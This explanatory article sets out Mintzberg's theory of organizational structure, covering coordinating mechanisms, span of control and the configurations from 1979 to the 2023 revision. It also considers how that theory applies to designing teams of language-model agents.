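# Mintzberg's theory of organizational structure as a model for designing teams of AI agents

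## What is organizational structure, and how is divided work coordinated?

Organizational structure is the way an organization divides its work into tasks and coordinates those tasks. The Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg set out one of the best-known theories of it in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979). He argued that people who divide a job among themselves have only a few basic ways to coordinate their work, the coordinating mechanisms, and that organizations tend to settle into a few consistent forms, the configurations, depending on which mechanism they rely on most. Mintzberg wrote about people, such as factory workers, surgeons, bank managers and professors, but designers of software agents have borrowed his theory since about 2001. Some of them now use it to plan teams in which several language models work on one job. Like factory owners, they have to decide how to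 divide the work and how to combine the results.

The book is a synthesis of other people's research. Mintzberg wanted to know how organizations form their strategies, and decided that he first had to learn how they structure themselves. He started with two boxes of more than 200 articles and book extracts, looking for studies of what organizations actually do. He complained that researchers in the field had worked separately and nobody had brought their results together. The theory can therefore be no better than those studies and the way he combined them. He admitted in the preface that the picture had perhaps come out too sharp, but he preferred that to a theory that hedges.

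Mintzberg continued to revise his theory. He condensed it into an article, *Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980), and published a shorter book in 1983. In *Our World of Organizations* (Mintzberg, 2023), an excerpt from a full revision, he explains that he wanted to draw on half a century of experience with organizations and to extend his five forms to seven. Over that time, he has added only one mechanism to his list of coordinating mechanisms.

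Before Mintzberg, writers on management mostly concentrated on one coordination mechanism each. Henri Fayol, and later Luther Gulick and Lyndall Urwick, wrote about formal authority, or who gives orders to whom. Frederick Taylor in the United States and Max Weber in Germany wrote about rules and programmed work. In 1939 Roethlisberger and Dickson published their interpretation of a series of experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, which made it hard to ignore that workers also coordinate informally with one another. Mintzberg treated all of these mechanisms as options open to the same organization. The idea of starting from modes of coordination also predates him. *Flexibility out of standardization*, an article on how the software industry organizes programmers, traces it to March and Simon in 1958 and to James Thompson in 1967.

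### A pottery studio grows

Mintzberg introduces the coordinating mechanisms through an invented pottery studio. Ms. Raku makes pots alone in her basement. She wedges the clay, forms the pots, tools them when they are half dry, then glazes and fires them. Because she does every step herself, there is nothing to coordinate. When orders exceed what she can make alone, she hires Miss Bisque to wedge clay and prepare glazes, and the two talk as they work. This is mutual adjustment, coordination by informal communication among the people who do the work.

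Next Ms. Raku hires three assistants from the local pottery school. They already know what to do, so five people coordinate as easily as two did. When she adds two more assistants, coordination breaks down. Miss Bisque trips over a pail of glaze and breaks five pots, and Ms. Raku opens the kiln to find hanging planters glazed fuchsia by mistake. There are 21 possible pairs among seven people, and chatting no longer keeps everyone informed. Ms. Raku is also spending more of her time with customers, so she makes Miss Bisque full-time studio manager. Miss Bisque now coordinates the other five by direct supervision, which means that one person gives specific orders to others.

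As the studio grows further, it hires a work study analyst, a specialist in how people carry out tasks, who splits production into four assembly lines (pots, ashtrays, planters and ceramic animals). Each worker now repeats one step and follows standard instructions. The studio stops selling to craft shops and accepts orders only by the gross. Finally, the company expands into tiles, bathroom fixtures and bricks, and Ms. Raku runs three divisions. She lets them decide how to make their products, but reviews their figures every quarter and steps in when profit or growth falls below budget.

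The craft and its equipment largely determine how the studio divides its labor. Coordination is the recurring problem, and the studio adopts most new mechanisms because an old one is no longer enough. Mintzberg made the story up, so it isn't evidence. Its order also differs slightly from the general sequence he goes on to describe, because the trained potters arrive before the studio has a supervisor, whereas in the sequence reliance on trained skill comes late.

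### The five parts of an organization

As the studio grows, it adds new kinds of people. Mintzberg sorts the members of any organization into five parts. The operating core consists of the people who make the product or deliver the service, such as assembly workers in a factory or professors in a university. A very small organization has hardly anyone else.

When operators can no longer coordinate their own work, the organization adds a manager, which creates a new division of labor between doing the work and supervising it. The top managers and their personal staff make up the strategic apex. They are responsible for the whole organization, deal with the outside world and usually have the largest say in strategy. The middle line is the chain of managers between the apex and the operators, with formal authority over those below. In the U.S. Army, it extends down to the sergeants. A middle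 manager passes orders down and information up, usually condensing the information first. For example, a sales manager may hear about every sale but report only a monthly total.

The technostructure consists of analysts who shape other people's work without doing it themselves. Work study analysts standardize how operators do their work, planners and accountants standardize the results, and trainers and recruiters standardize skills. As the organization relies more on these analysts, managers lose some control, just as operators had earlier lost some to managers. The analysts coordinate their own work largely by talking to one another.

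Everything else is support staff, the units that help the organization from outside the main flow of work. In a university, these include the payroll office, bookstore, mailroom and faculty club. Mintzberg thought earlier writers had almost entirely overlooked this part, usually by grouping it with the analysts as "staff". He separates the two because an analyst such as an industrial engineer is there to change a factory's methods, while a support unit such as the cafeteria provides meals and leaves those methods alone. Following Thompson, he argues that a manufacturer runs its own cafeteria, rather than buying meals from someone else, to reduce uncertainty.

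### The coordinating mechanisms

The mechanisms differ in who decides how the pieces of work will fit together, when they decide, and how much effort the coordination takes. Mintzberg does not compare them in quite this way, but his examples show most of these differences.

Under mutual adjustment, the people doing the work decide how to coordinate it as they go along, like two people in a canoe watching each other's strokes. This suits small groups because nobody has to prepare anything, but talking takes time and attention away from the work. Mintzberg cites a 1959 study by Miller, who noted that coal mining groups of as many as 41 men had functioned effectively. Miller also warned that a group that waits too long to appoint a manager spends more and more of its energy on holding itself together.

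Under direct supervision, one person decides, issues instructions and watches what happens, again while the work is going on. In Mintzberg's phrase, "one brain coordinates several hands." The operators save the time they would have spent negotiating with one another, but coordination now depends on the supervisor's attention, which is limited. Herbert Simon, whom Mintzberg quotes on this point, called attention the chief bottleneck in organizational activity and thought it grew narrower towards the top. The supervisor also has to work from what the others report, and so can't take into account anything they leave out.

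Standardization settles how work will be coordinated before it begins. In its most thorough form, the standardization of work processes, an analyst specifies the steps. Mintzberg once watched a man in a bakery ladle cherry or blueberry filling into pie crusts as they came round on a turntable, thousands of times a day. He could do this without close supervision and without talking to the workers who placed the crusts under and over the filling, because the turntable's designer had already coordinated the three of them. Other process standards are looser, such as a rule that a purchasing agent must get three bids on any order over $10,000. The organization has to do the design work in advance, and coordination can suffer when something happens that the designer did not foresee. In 1965, for example, much of the electric grid linking Canada and the northeastern United States went dark. Wren,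 a historian of management, blamed the system's automatic operation and its few provisions for linking its separate but interdependent parts in an emergency.

An organization can also coordinate work through the standardization of outputs, specifying the result and leaving the method to the worker. A taxi passenger names the destination and the driver picks the route. In the pottery, the wedger has to deliver clay in four-pound lumps, so the thrower knows they will make pots of a certain size. A planner, or a manager like Ms. Raku, sets the standard beforehand, and someone checks afterwards whether the worker has met it. The organization therefore needs results it can state and measure, and it discovers failures only after the work is done. Without any such check, Mintzberg remarks, a failing branch of a large retail chain might go unnoticed for years.

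Sometimes neither the steps nor the results of work can be standardized, and the remaining option is to standardize the worker's skills. Mintzberg takes his example, the colonial governor, from the writer Antony Jay. A king whose letters took months to make the round trip could not supervise a governor and could hardly write a manual for the job, so he trained governors himself and then trusted them. Similarly, an anesthesiologist and a surgeon removing an appendix hardly need to speak, because each knows from training what to expect of the other. Gosselin observed a five-hour open-heart operation and noticed almost no informal communication between the two specialties. Mintzberg (2023), in *Simply Organizing*, finds the same thing in baseball's double play, where the shortstop flips the ball to the second baseman, who throws to first. Standardized skills help least with novelty; Mintzberg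 asks, "Would you like to be operated on by a creative surgeon?" The decisive choices are made years earlier by whoever designs the training, often a school or a profession, and someone outside the organization often pays for it.

The sixth mechanism is the standardization of norms, which is coordination through shared beliefs. It appears only in the last pages of the 1979 book, where Mintzberg speculates about "missionary" organizations whose members, once indoctrinated, can work without central control because everyone can trust them to pursue the same goals. *Designing for Balance*, a master's thesis comparing theories of organization design (Zapala, 2025), reports that by 2023 Mintzberg listed it alongside the other five. Founders and leaders presumably set the norms, long before any particular task comes up. Indoctrination takes effort, and perhaps also makes members somewhat alike.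 One writer said the department-store company Sears could leave its store managers alone because everyone there "thinks alike anyway."

These mechanisms overlap in real organizations. In 1979 Mintzberg used American football to illustrate direct supervision, since the quarterback calls the plays. In *Simply Organizing* he uses it to illustrate programmed work, since the plays have numbers and the players carry them out as drilled. Both descriptions are right. Not everyone considers the list complete, either. *New Coordination Mechanisms*, a chapter in a book on automated organizations, calls the original five traditional and adds that students of organizations have explored others.

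All the coordinating mechanisms also involve control, except perhaps mutual adjustment. In 1979 Mintzberg more or less equated coordination with control, but Zapala reports that by the 2023 revision he had separated them and described mutual adjustment as "a coordination without control". Direct supervision concentrates decisions the most, mutual adjustment the least, and the forms of standardization fall in between.

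### From talk to rules and back again

Mintzberg puts the mechanisms in a rough order. As work grows more complicated, the favored mechanism shifts from mutual adjustment to direct supervision and then to standardization. Organizations prefer to standardize the work process, which is possible when tasks are simple and routine. If tasks are too complex for that, they try to standardize outputs, and if that fails too, they standardize skills instead. When a task changes too quickly for any of these standards, they return to mutual adjustment.

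Informal talk coordinates both the two people in the canoe and the thousands of specialists who first put a man on the moon. The moon project had schedules, specifications and many managers, but nobody could be sure at the outset exactly what needed doing. The specialists learned this as they worked, so they had to keep adapting to one another. Jay Galbraith, who studied the aircraft maker Boeing, defined uncertainty, in Zapala's account, as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. People can plan a task only as far as they understand it in advance, and they must work out the rest as they go.

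Galbraith, on whom Mintzberg drew, put two of the steps in the opposite order, with organizations trying rules first and referring problems up the hierarchy only afterwards. Mintzberg's sequence also combines changes in group size with changes in the work. In his account, groups move from talk to a supervisor mainly because they get bigger (more than five or six people in a pottery studio, fifteen in a war canoe), but they make the later moves because the work changes in kind. Since a group of four can have a very hard task and a group of forty a very easy one, a single scale from simple to complicated does not show how either should coordinate. It seems safer to read the sequence as two claims, one about group size and one about how far anybody can specify the work beforehand.

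Mintzberg says that most organizations use all five mechanisms and that, to some extent, one can substitute for another. A group may fall back on mutual adjustment when the coordination is too much for one person to handle, and it may need one person to guide it when its members cannot agree. The work-group researchers Emery and Trist argued in 1960 that a group works well only if it manages its own coordination. Mintzberg agreed that some units must rely on mutual adjustment, but replied that no unit exists without some recourse to direct supervision, because even in the most automated factory, machines break down and people fail to show up.

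### Counting the links

Simple arithmetic explains the trouble in the pottery. In a group of *n* people, each can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying gives *n*(*n* − 1), but that counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. If one person is a supervisor and everyone else deals only with that person, there are *n* − 1 links.

| People in the group | Possible pairs | Links to one supervisor |
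|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |

Ten people can form 45 pairs, but if one of them supervises the rest, there are only 9 links between supervisor and worker. When Ms. Raku's group grew from five people to seven, the number of possible pairs rose from 10 to 21. Under a supervisor, each new person adds only one link.

These are possible links, and people in a real studio do not all need to talk to one another. A sensible division of labor reduces the number who do. Having a supervisor also helps less than the table suggests. In a group of ten where everyone talks to everyone, each person has nine links. If one of them becomes the supervisor, the other nine have one link each, but the supervisor still has nine. The supervisor may well be worse off than before, because a message between two workers now has to pass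 through the supervisor, who must understand it.

A taller hierarchy is one remedy for that. Mintzberg describes a 1969 laboratory experiment in which Carzo and Yanouzas compared two structures, each with fifteen people and fourteen links. In the flat structure, one person supervised the other fourteen. The tall structure had four levels, with two people under each superior. Nobody in it dealt directly with more than three others, but a message from the bottom took three steps to reach the top instead of one. The groups had to estimate demand for an imaginary product in seven regions and decide how much to order. Both kinds of group took about the same time, because the tall groups spent longer passing decisions through the levels, while the flat groups spent longer settling differences among so many subordinates. The tall groups did better on profit and return on investment, and the experimenters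 suggested that this was because each decision had gone through more rounds of scrutiny.

In contrast, a later study by Ivancevich and Donnelly (1975) found that trade salespeople in the flattest organization reported less anxiety and performed more efficiently than those in taller ones. The two results may be compatible, because the laboratory groups had to combine their estimates into one decision, while salespeople can mostly visit customers without waiting for a colleague and lose little if nobody checks their work.

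Standardization reduces the number of communication links in regular use. If workers can follow their instructions and trust that the others are following theirs, they don't ordinarily need to talk to each other or to the supervisor. They need the supervisor again when something goes wrong.

### How many people under one manager?

The number of positions or units under one manager is called the span of control, though Mintzberg prefers the term unit size. Researchers have found much larger units than older writers prescribed. Urwick said that no supervisor can directly supervise more than five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks". Joan Woodward, who studied industrial firms in one region of England in the 1950s, found that first-line supervisors in mass production had on average close to fifty workers each, and in some cases over ninety. At Sears, 44 senior executives reported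 to one merchandising vice-president. The Bank of America ran more than 600 California branches directly from headquarters.

Mintzberg argues that this is because supervision is only one of the coordinating mechanisms. The more an organization coordinates by standardization of any kind, the larger its units can be, because standards replace some of the manager's supervision. Woodward's figures fit this. Her mass producers were the most bureaucratic of her firms, and groups under first-line supervisors were smaller in the others. They averaged below twenty-five in firms that made single units or small batches, and below fifteen in firms that ran continuous processes such as oil refining. Standardized skills also allow larger units. At the time of writing, Mintzberg and fifty colleagues worked in a single university unit under one dean, with no department heads, and by his account it ran smoothly.

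Mutual adjustment, by contrast, keeps units small, because people who must keep adapting to one another need frequent, easy contact. Mintzberg cites a review in which one study found groups of more than ten splitting into cliques and another put the best size for reaching consensus at five to seven. The head of a research team that coordinates by talking therefore has a narrow span of control, which sounds like tight control, even though the team gets very little direct supervision. For this reason, Mintzberg prefers the term "unit size" to "span of control". A large unit does not mean freedom either, since rules often bind the workers in the largest units most closely. When he spoke to eighty managers of Canadian bank branches, they wanted to discuss only their frustration at head-office rules that kept them from really managing.

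Urwick's qualification about interlocking work matters a good deal. Thompson distinguished three ways in which tasks can depend on one another. In pooled coupling, people share resources but otherwise work alone, like teachers in a school. In sequential coupling, each person hands work to the next, like runners in a relay race. In reciprocal coupling, the work goes back and forth, as when an airline's maintenance crew returns an aircraft to the pilots, who later bring it back for repair. Bank branches have little to do with one another, so headquarters can oversee hundreds of them. Mintzberg uses the same distinction to explain why some studies find highly trained professionals in large units and others find them in small ones. Accountants who serve their own clients can work in large units because they have little to settle among themselves, while researchers on a joint project have more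 to settle and need smaller units. In a study of 254 government finance departments, Meyer found the smallest spans where expertise was highest, but attributed this to the need for frequent consultation rather than to the expertise itself.

### Language models, agents and teams

The workers in an AI team are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. Developers commonly charge by the token, so the number of tokens roughly measures both how much a model has processed and what it costs. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, the material for the task, and whatever the model has produced so far. Text that no longer fits doesn't affect what the model produces next, unless something puts it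 back in.

A language-model agent is a language model with instructions, tools and a loop in which it acts towards a goal. Suppose its job is to fix a bug in a program. The model outputs a request to open a file, and ordinary software opens the file and adds its contents to the context window. The model then outputs its next step, perhaps an edit or a test. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit the designer set.

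An agent team is several such agents working on one job. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. In many teams one agent is an orchestrator, which divides the job, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A team is hierarchical if at least one agent can order another to do or redo work, and flat otherwise. Agents usually coordinate by sending each other text, and every message takes up tokens in the receiver's context window.

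The arithmetic of the pottery studio therefore applies to AI agents almost literally. If each of ten agents sends a 500-token report to the other nine every round, there are 90 deliveries and 45,000 tokens to process. If one of the ten is instead an orchestrator that receives nine reports and sends nine replies of the same length, the total falls to 9,000 tokens. The orchestrator still takes in 4,500 tokens a round, as much as each agent did when all ten reported to one another. After twenty rounds, if nobody discards anything, the orchestrator has 90,000 tokens of other agents' reports in its context window, and each of the nine workers has 10,000 tokens of replies.

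## What are Mintzberg's configurations, and why should there be so few?

A configuration is a set of structural choices and circumstances that fit together. Mintzberg described five: Simple Structure, Machine Bureaucracy, Professional Bureaucracy, Divisionalized Form and Adhocracy. He also listed nine design parameters, which are features of a structure that a designer can set. Even if each had only two settings, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible structures. He argued that most of these combinations work badly, because a choice about one parameter limits the sensible choices about the others, and the organization's circumstances limit them further.

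### What a designer can set

Three of the nine parameters concern individual jobs. Job specialization covers both how many tasks a job contains and how much control the worker has over them. An assembly worker has few tasks and little control over them, while a surgeon also has a narrow job but decides how to do it. Behavior formalization means using rules, job descriptions and instructions to standardize how people work. Training and indoctrination give people standard skills and beliefs, mostly before they start the job.

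Designers also decide how to group jobs into units and how large to make each unit (its span of control). They can group by function, putting all the salespeople together, or by market, putting together everyone who works on one product or serves one region. Two other parameters link the units. Planning and control systems standardize outputs, either by specifying a result in advance, such as a hole two centimeters wide, or by measuring results over a period, such as a division's sales growth in a quarter. Liaison devices encourage people in different units to talk to each other. They range from a single go-between or a task force to a matrix structure, in which two or more managers share responsibility for the same decisions.

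The last two parameters determine who decides. Vertical decentralization passes formal power down the chain of managers. Horizontal decentralization moves power, mostly informal, to people outside that chain, such as analysts and operators. Mintzberg distinguishes five combinations:

- In vertical and horizontal centralization, top managers keep nearly all the power.
- In limited horizontal decentralization, they keep the formal power, but analysts gain informal power by writing everyone else's standards.
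- In limited vertical decentralization, they hand much of their power to the heads of divisions, and it mostly stops there.
- In vertical and horizontal decentralization, power passes all the way down to the operators.
- In selective decentralization, different groups hold power over different decisions.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared firms in three industries and found selective decentralization in the plastics companies. People low in the hierarchy made the research decisions, people in the middle made the marketing decisions, and people near the top made the production decisions.

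Mintzberg calls a structure bureaucratic if it relies on standardization of any kind, and organic if it relies on direct supervision or mutual adjustment. He uses "bureaucratic" as a neutral term, and it doesn't imply central control. A hospital is bureaucratic in this sense because its surgeons follow standard procedures, even though the surgeons hold much of the power.

### Which circumstances matter?

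For about twenty years before Mintzberg's book, researchers looked for the circumstances that affect which structure works. He sorts these circumstances, called contingency factors, into four groups.

One group is age and size. Older organizations tend to formalize their work because they have handled the same situations before, and larger ones because the same situations come up so often. Another is the technical system, the equipment and methods that operators use. The more closely it regulates their work, the more bureaucratic the operating core becomes. If the equipment is also hard to understand, the organization needs specialists to choose and maintain it, and has to give them power over technical decisions.

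An organization's environment, meaning everything outside it, varies in stability, complexity, market diversity and hostility. Stability and complexity are easy to confuse. A dice player understands the game completely but can't predict the next roll, so the player's environment is simple and dynamic. A surgeon spends years learning to operate but can usually predict fairly well how an operation will turn out, so the surgeon's environment is complex and stable.

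The remaining group concerns power. Outside owners and governments tend to hold the chief executive responsible and impose explicit standards, which makes an organization more centralized and formal. Managers may also copy a structure because it is fashionable. One container company in Lawrence and Lorsch's study had a simple, stable market but used special managers to connect its departments, and it performed poorly. Mintzberg likens this arrangement to four people in a car all trying to choose the route downtown.

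### Three hypotheses about fit

Mintzberg distinguishes three hypotheses about what makes a structure effective. The congruence hypothesis is that the structure must fit the situation. The configuration hypothesis is that the design parameters must fit one another. The extended configuration hypothesis is that both must hold, so that structure and situation form one consistent cluster.

An organization's fit with its situation can conflict with the consistency of its structure. In a young mass-production firm, strict rules would suit the machinery, but the firm has not yet had time to write them. Mintzberg concedes that an organization facing such conflicting demands has to give up some fit to keep its structure consistent.

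Mintzberg's main support for the configuration hypothesis is a study by Pradip Khandwalla of 79 American manufacturing firms. No single structural feature correlated significantly with performance, but Khandwalla found eleven relationships between structural features that held only among the more profitable firms, and two that held only among the less profitable. For instance, centralized decisions seemed to be associated with success if the firm was also small and did without formal controls. Because the study measured everything at about the same time, we can't tell whether consistency made these firms profitable or profit gave them the money to put their structures in order.

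Under the extended hypothesis, structure can also affect circumstances. Bureaucracies try to grow, and innovative firms look for changing markets where they can outmaneuver bureaucracies. If organizations choose their surroundings to suit their structures, some of the 512 combinations will be rare even if they are possible.

### Four environments and a fifth form

The best argument for a small number of forms is based on whether the environment is simple or complex, and whether it is stable or dynamic. In a simple environment, one person can understand everything that matters and make the decisions, but a complex one is too much for one person to understand, so experts have to share the power. In a stable environment, people can set standards in advance, but in a dynamic one those standards soon go out of date, so the organization has to coordinate as it goes along. Combining the two distinctions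 gives four forms.

| | Stable environment | Dynamic environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex environment** | Professional Bureaucracy | Adhocracy |
| **Simple environment** | Machine Bureaucracy | Simple Structure |

The Divisionalized Form is not in this table because it depends on a third dimension, market diversity. A company that makes containers, grows wheat and serves fast food has diverse markets, although each business is simple. It can give each market to a separate division and judge the divisions by their results. Such a company's environment is usually neither very complex nor very dynamic, so by the table alone it would be a Machine Bureaucracy.

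| Configuration | Main coordinating mechanism | Key part | Decentralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Structure | Direct supervision | Strategic apex | Vertical and horizontal centralization |
| Machine Bureaucracy | Standardization of work processes | Technostructure | Limited horizontal |
| Professional Bureaucracy | Standardization of skills | Operating core | Vertical and horizontal |
| Divisionalized Form | Standardization of outputs | Middle line | Limited vertical |
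| Adhocracy | Mutual adjustment | Support staff | Selective |

Each of the five forms has its own coordinating mechanism, key part and kind of decentralization. Mintzberg said he noticed this match only after settling on the forms, but he admitted that he then slightly adjusted his kinds of decentralization. The match is also inexact, because in one version of Adhocracy the operating core is a key part too. It is therefore weak evidence that there are exactly five forms. The argument from environments is stronger because it gives a reason for each step.

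### The five configurations

Mintzberg's example of a **Simple Structure** is Chez Lutin, his name for a retailer in the north of France. A husband and wife own and manage its five stores, which sell novelties such as scarves and belts that change almost weekly in high season. All fifty salespeople report directly to the owners, who have no store managers and visit every store every day. There are hardly any rules, and the overall sales and cost figures run about a year late. This works because two people can understand the whole business and change course quickly. Other organizations often adopt this form temporarily in a crisis, when they need quick decisions.

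The weakness of this structure is that it depends on the chief. Mintzberg points out that one heart attack can remove the organization's main means of coordination. A chief can also get lost in the details, and some entrepreneurs are in the back fixing a machine when creditors come to close the firm.

Post offices, airlines and car makers are typically **Machine Bureaucracies**. Their environments are simple and stable, or at least predictable enough for analysts to write procedures. Airline passengers, for example, expect pilots to have a procedure for landing in fog before they encounter it. The procedures bind managers too. When Antony Jay ran a program production department at the BBC, he had to apply to one department to promote an assistant to producer, to another to have a film editor work on a Saturday, and to another for new carpets. The heads of three such departments had no common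 boss below the Director-General.

The Machine Bureaucracy is efficient but hard on the people at the bottom. A spot-welder at a Ford plant told the interviewer Studs Terkel that he did 32 jobs on each car, 48 cars an hour, eight hours a day, which is 12,288 pushes of the same button a day. Some people like routine work, and a supermarket checker told Terkel that she grew lonesome for the store after a few days' vacation. But bored workers are often absent or careless, managers respond with tighter controls, and the work gets duller. The British retailer Marks and Spencer removed controls instead, getting rid of its time clocks, sales receipts and inventory cards. Its owners estimated that this let them eliminate 8,000 of its 28,000 jobs. Machine Bureaucracies are also slow to adapt when conditions change.

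In a **Professional Bureaucracy**, such as a general hospital or a university, the work is predictable but hard for outsiders to understand. The operators arrive with standard skills and largely control their own work. A new hospital can therefore work this way almost from the start, whereas a factory needs time to develop its own standards. Mintzberg argues that even a university that taught only Latin, ancient Greek and Sanskrit would not centralize, because its administrators could not master all three. The professionals also control much of the administration. The support staff have no such freedom and usually work in a small, separate Machine Bureaucracy.

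Professionals sort clients into categories they already have a treatment for, so cardiac patients go to the cardiac department. A patient whose illness crosses two specialties may therefore get poor care even if both departments are excellent. Mintzberg's *Understanding Organizations Finally* lists disjointedness and conflict as the drawbacks of this form.

The **Divisionalized Form** is one structure laid over several others. A headquarters sets targets for divisions that each serve their own market, and checks the results. Power goes mainly to the heads of the divisions, which is why Mintzberg objects to calling such companies decentralized. General Motors in the 1920s, the most famous example, was relatively centralized. Diverse markets encourage companies to adopt this form, but the technical system has to be divisible too. A bakery with sales of $2 million in two states can build a plant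 in each, while an aluminum producer a hundred times its size may be able to afford only one smelter. In samples of the 500 largest American companies, Richard Rumelt found that the share with product divisions rose from 20 percent in 1949 to 76 percent in 1969, and he attributed part of the rise to fashion.

The weakness of the Divisionalized Form is its reliance on clear numerical targets. A division can meet them most easily if its work is stable and its goals are simple, so they push it towards Machine Bureaucracy even if another structure would suit it better. Outside business, good measures are often hard to find. A university system that judged its campuses by their number of graduates would learn little about how well they teach.

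**Adhocracy** suits complex work that nobody has done before. Experts from different specialties form small project teams and work out together what to do. A consulting firm may need this form if its consultants treat each client's problem as new, because they then need one another. Another firm in the same business may suit a Professional Bureaucracy, where consultants work alone and match each problem to a technique they already know. Mintzberg calls the form an Operating Adhocracy when the projects are for clients, as in an advertising agency, and an Administrative Adhocracy when they serve the organization itself, as at NASA. In an Administrative Adhocracy, many of the experts belong to the support staff.

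Adhocracies are seldom stable. NASA's Manned Spaceflight Center reorganized seventeen times in its first eight years. Operating Adhocracies can never be sure where their next project will come from, and many close early or fall back on a set of standard skills and become Professional Bureaucracies. Mintzberg also calls the form inefficient and says it tends to drift.

### Who benefits from each form?

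An organization's form depends on its members' interests as well as its environment. Each group has more influence under some forms than others, and Mintzberg describes how five groups pull the organization in different directions. Top managers want to centralize, which leads towards a Simple Structure. Analysts favor standard procedures, which it is their job to design, and so promote Machine Bureaucracy. Operators want freedom from managers and analysts, and can most easily claim it as professionals, which favors Professional Bureaucracy. Middle managers want self-contained units under their own control, as in the Divisionalized Form. Support specialists gain little from being left alone and have the most influence when others need their expertise for joint decisions, which favors Adhocracy.

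Mintzberg illustrates the pulls with a film company. One great director will centralize it, while several will probably split it into divisions. Skilled actors and camera crews making standard industrial films can work as a Professional Bureaucracy. A company that mass-produces spaghetti westerns with unskilled staff is likely to become a Machine Bureaucracy. A company that wants to make something new needs its director, designer, actors and camera operators to collaborate, as in an Adhocracy.

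The table of environments shows which form would work, but the pulls can produce a different one, because the group that wins may press for a form that doesn't suit the market. Mintzberg thought top managers have the advantage because most organizations need a hierarchy, so organizations often end up more centralized than they should be. Henry Ford, who built an internal spy network to keep control, nearly destroyed his company in his later years.

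### Mixtures

Mintzberg recognized that some organizations combine forms. A symphony orchestra, he suggests, combines Simple Structure with Professional Bureaucracy. It hires highly trained musicians and relies on their standard skills, but it also needs a strong conductor to hold them together. An organization can also use different forms in different parts. Some of his students studied the Canadian subsidiary of a European recording company, where managers sent from Europe handled the finances in an orderly way. A separate group worked very informally to choose which Canadian singers and songs to record, because hits lasted about three months and the Europeans didn't know local tastes.

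Other mixtures work badly. Some companies give middle managers autonomy subject to performance targets, then take it away by giving them direct orders. Governments sometimes hold schools and police forces to account so strictly that they become Machine Bureaucracies instead of Professional Bureaucracies.

Mintzberg deliberately exaggerated the pure types, and wrote that every sentence in his description of them was an overstatement. Treating the types as exaggerations makes the theory more believable but also harder to test. Hardly any single case can count against it, because an organization that matches none of the types can be classed as a hybrid or as in transition between two types. The extended configuration hypothesis is easier to test, since researchers can check whether consistent organizations perform better.

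### What happens when machines do the routine work?

Mintzberg claimed that automation frees an organization's administration from bureaucracy, though one might expect it to do the opposite. In mass production, routine work bores the operators, so managers watch them and analysts write rules for them, and the habit of control spreads up to the top of the organization. If machines do the operating work, nobody has to motivate or discipline the operators, and the standards that the analysts used to impose on people are "built right into the machines."

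The people who remain are mostly specialists who design, choose and maintain the equipment. Their work is complex and not routine, so they coordinate largely by talking to each other in small groups. The operating core is more standardized than ever, but hardly anyone works in it, and the administration around it can become an Adhocracy. Mintzberg based this largely on Woodward's continuous-process firms, where she found it extremely difficult to tell managers who gave orders from specialists who gave advice. He concluded, paradoxically, that one cure for impersonal bureaucracy may be to regulate the operating work more, to the point of automating it.

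The effect depends on how much routine human work is left. Steel companies also use continuous processes, but they need large workforces and are structured more like mass producers. Automation makes an organization a more pleasant place to work partly because the people who had the dullest jobs no longer work there. Mintzberg noted that it also brings new conflicts among the specialists, and wondered whether it might make service more impersonal for customers.

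### From five forms to seven

In 1980 Mintzberg was already willing to consider a sixth form if it had its own coordinating mechanism and dominant part. His candidate was the missionary organization, coordinated by shared norms, with ideology as its dominant part. He also renamed the original forms. *Mintzberg's Organizational Configurations*, a Mind Tools guide for managers, uses "entrepreneurial organization" for Simple Structure and "machine organization" for Machine Bureaucracy.

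The 2023 book describes seven forms. The four basic ones are those in the table of environments, renamed: the Personal Enterprise (Simple Structure), the Programmed Machine (Machine Bureaucracy), the Professional Assembly (Professional Bureaucracy) and the Project Pioneer (Adhocracy). Mintzberg compares them to a corner diner, a fast-food franchise, a gourmet restaurant and a catered event.

Mintzberg then adds three forces that can act on any organization. Separation gives units more autonomy and dominates in the Divisional Form. Culture draws people together and dominates in the Community Ship, which is much like the missionary organization. Conflict drives people apart and dominates in the Political Arena. The Divisionalized Form is therefore no longer one of the basic forms, which makes sense because it never fitted the table of environments.

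The Political Arena breaks the rule that Mintzberg set in 1980, because conflict isn't a way of coordinating work, though it may be useful, for example when whistleblowers challenge managers who have stopped listening. There are now seven forms and only six coordinating mechanisms, so the one-to-one match that once impressed him no longer holds. A year after the book, Mintzberg's *Four Forms That Fit Most Organizations* (2024) presented only the basic four.

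Mintzberg has also become more wary of consistency, which in 1979 he treated as the mark of an effective organization. In the later book, he argues that pure forms do not and should not exist, because the dominant force drives out everything else. He imagines a Programmed Machine that puts its research laboratory in the countryside to protect it from headquarters. A controller arrives at nine in the morning, finds nobody there, and asks why the researchers can't start at 8:30 like everybody else, when they had been struggling with new software until two that morning. Mintzberg's remedy is to anchor each form with a second force, such as some concern for efficiency to restrain a Project Pioneer.

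This is hard to reconcile with the configuration hypothesis. If consistency helps only up to a point, a designer needs to know where that point is, and the later book offers little help. *Organizations Again*, a review of the book in Stanford Social Innovation Review, uses the university as an example of a hybrid, in which autonomous professors, research teams that resemble Project Pioneers, and support offices that run like Programmed Machines all have to work together. Mintzberg now thinks that every real organization is to some extent a mixture, but the reviewer complains that he leaves hybrids to the end of the book and analyzes them too little.

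## Do studies of human organizations support the theory?

Mintzberg's theory makes three claims: that the coordinating mechanisms are a useful list of the ways people make divided work fit together, that organizations fall into clusters resembling his configurations, and that an organization performs better the more closely it matches one of those configurations. The list could be useful even if the other two claims are false, and organizations might cluster merely because they copy each other, rather than because it helps them perform better. Researchers have hardly tested the list. They have found some of the clusters, but the most direct tests of the claim about performance contradicted it.

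### Is the list of mechanisms complete?

Mintzberg's distinctions between coordination mechanisms seem to matter in practice. For example, units that rely on standards tend to be much larger than units that rely on talk. It is less clear that his list is complete. *New Coordination Mechanisms* discusses three additions: values and norms, contracts, and politics. Mintzberg himself now includes norms in his list.

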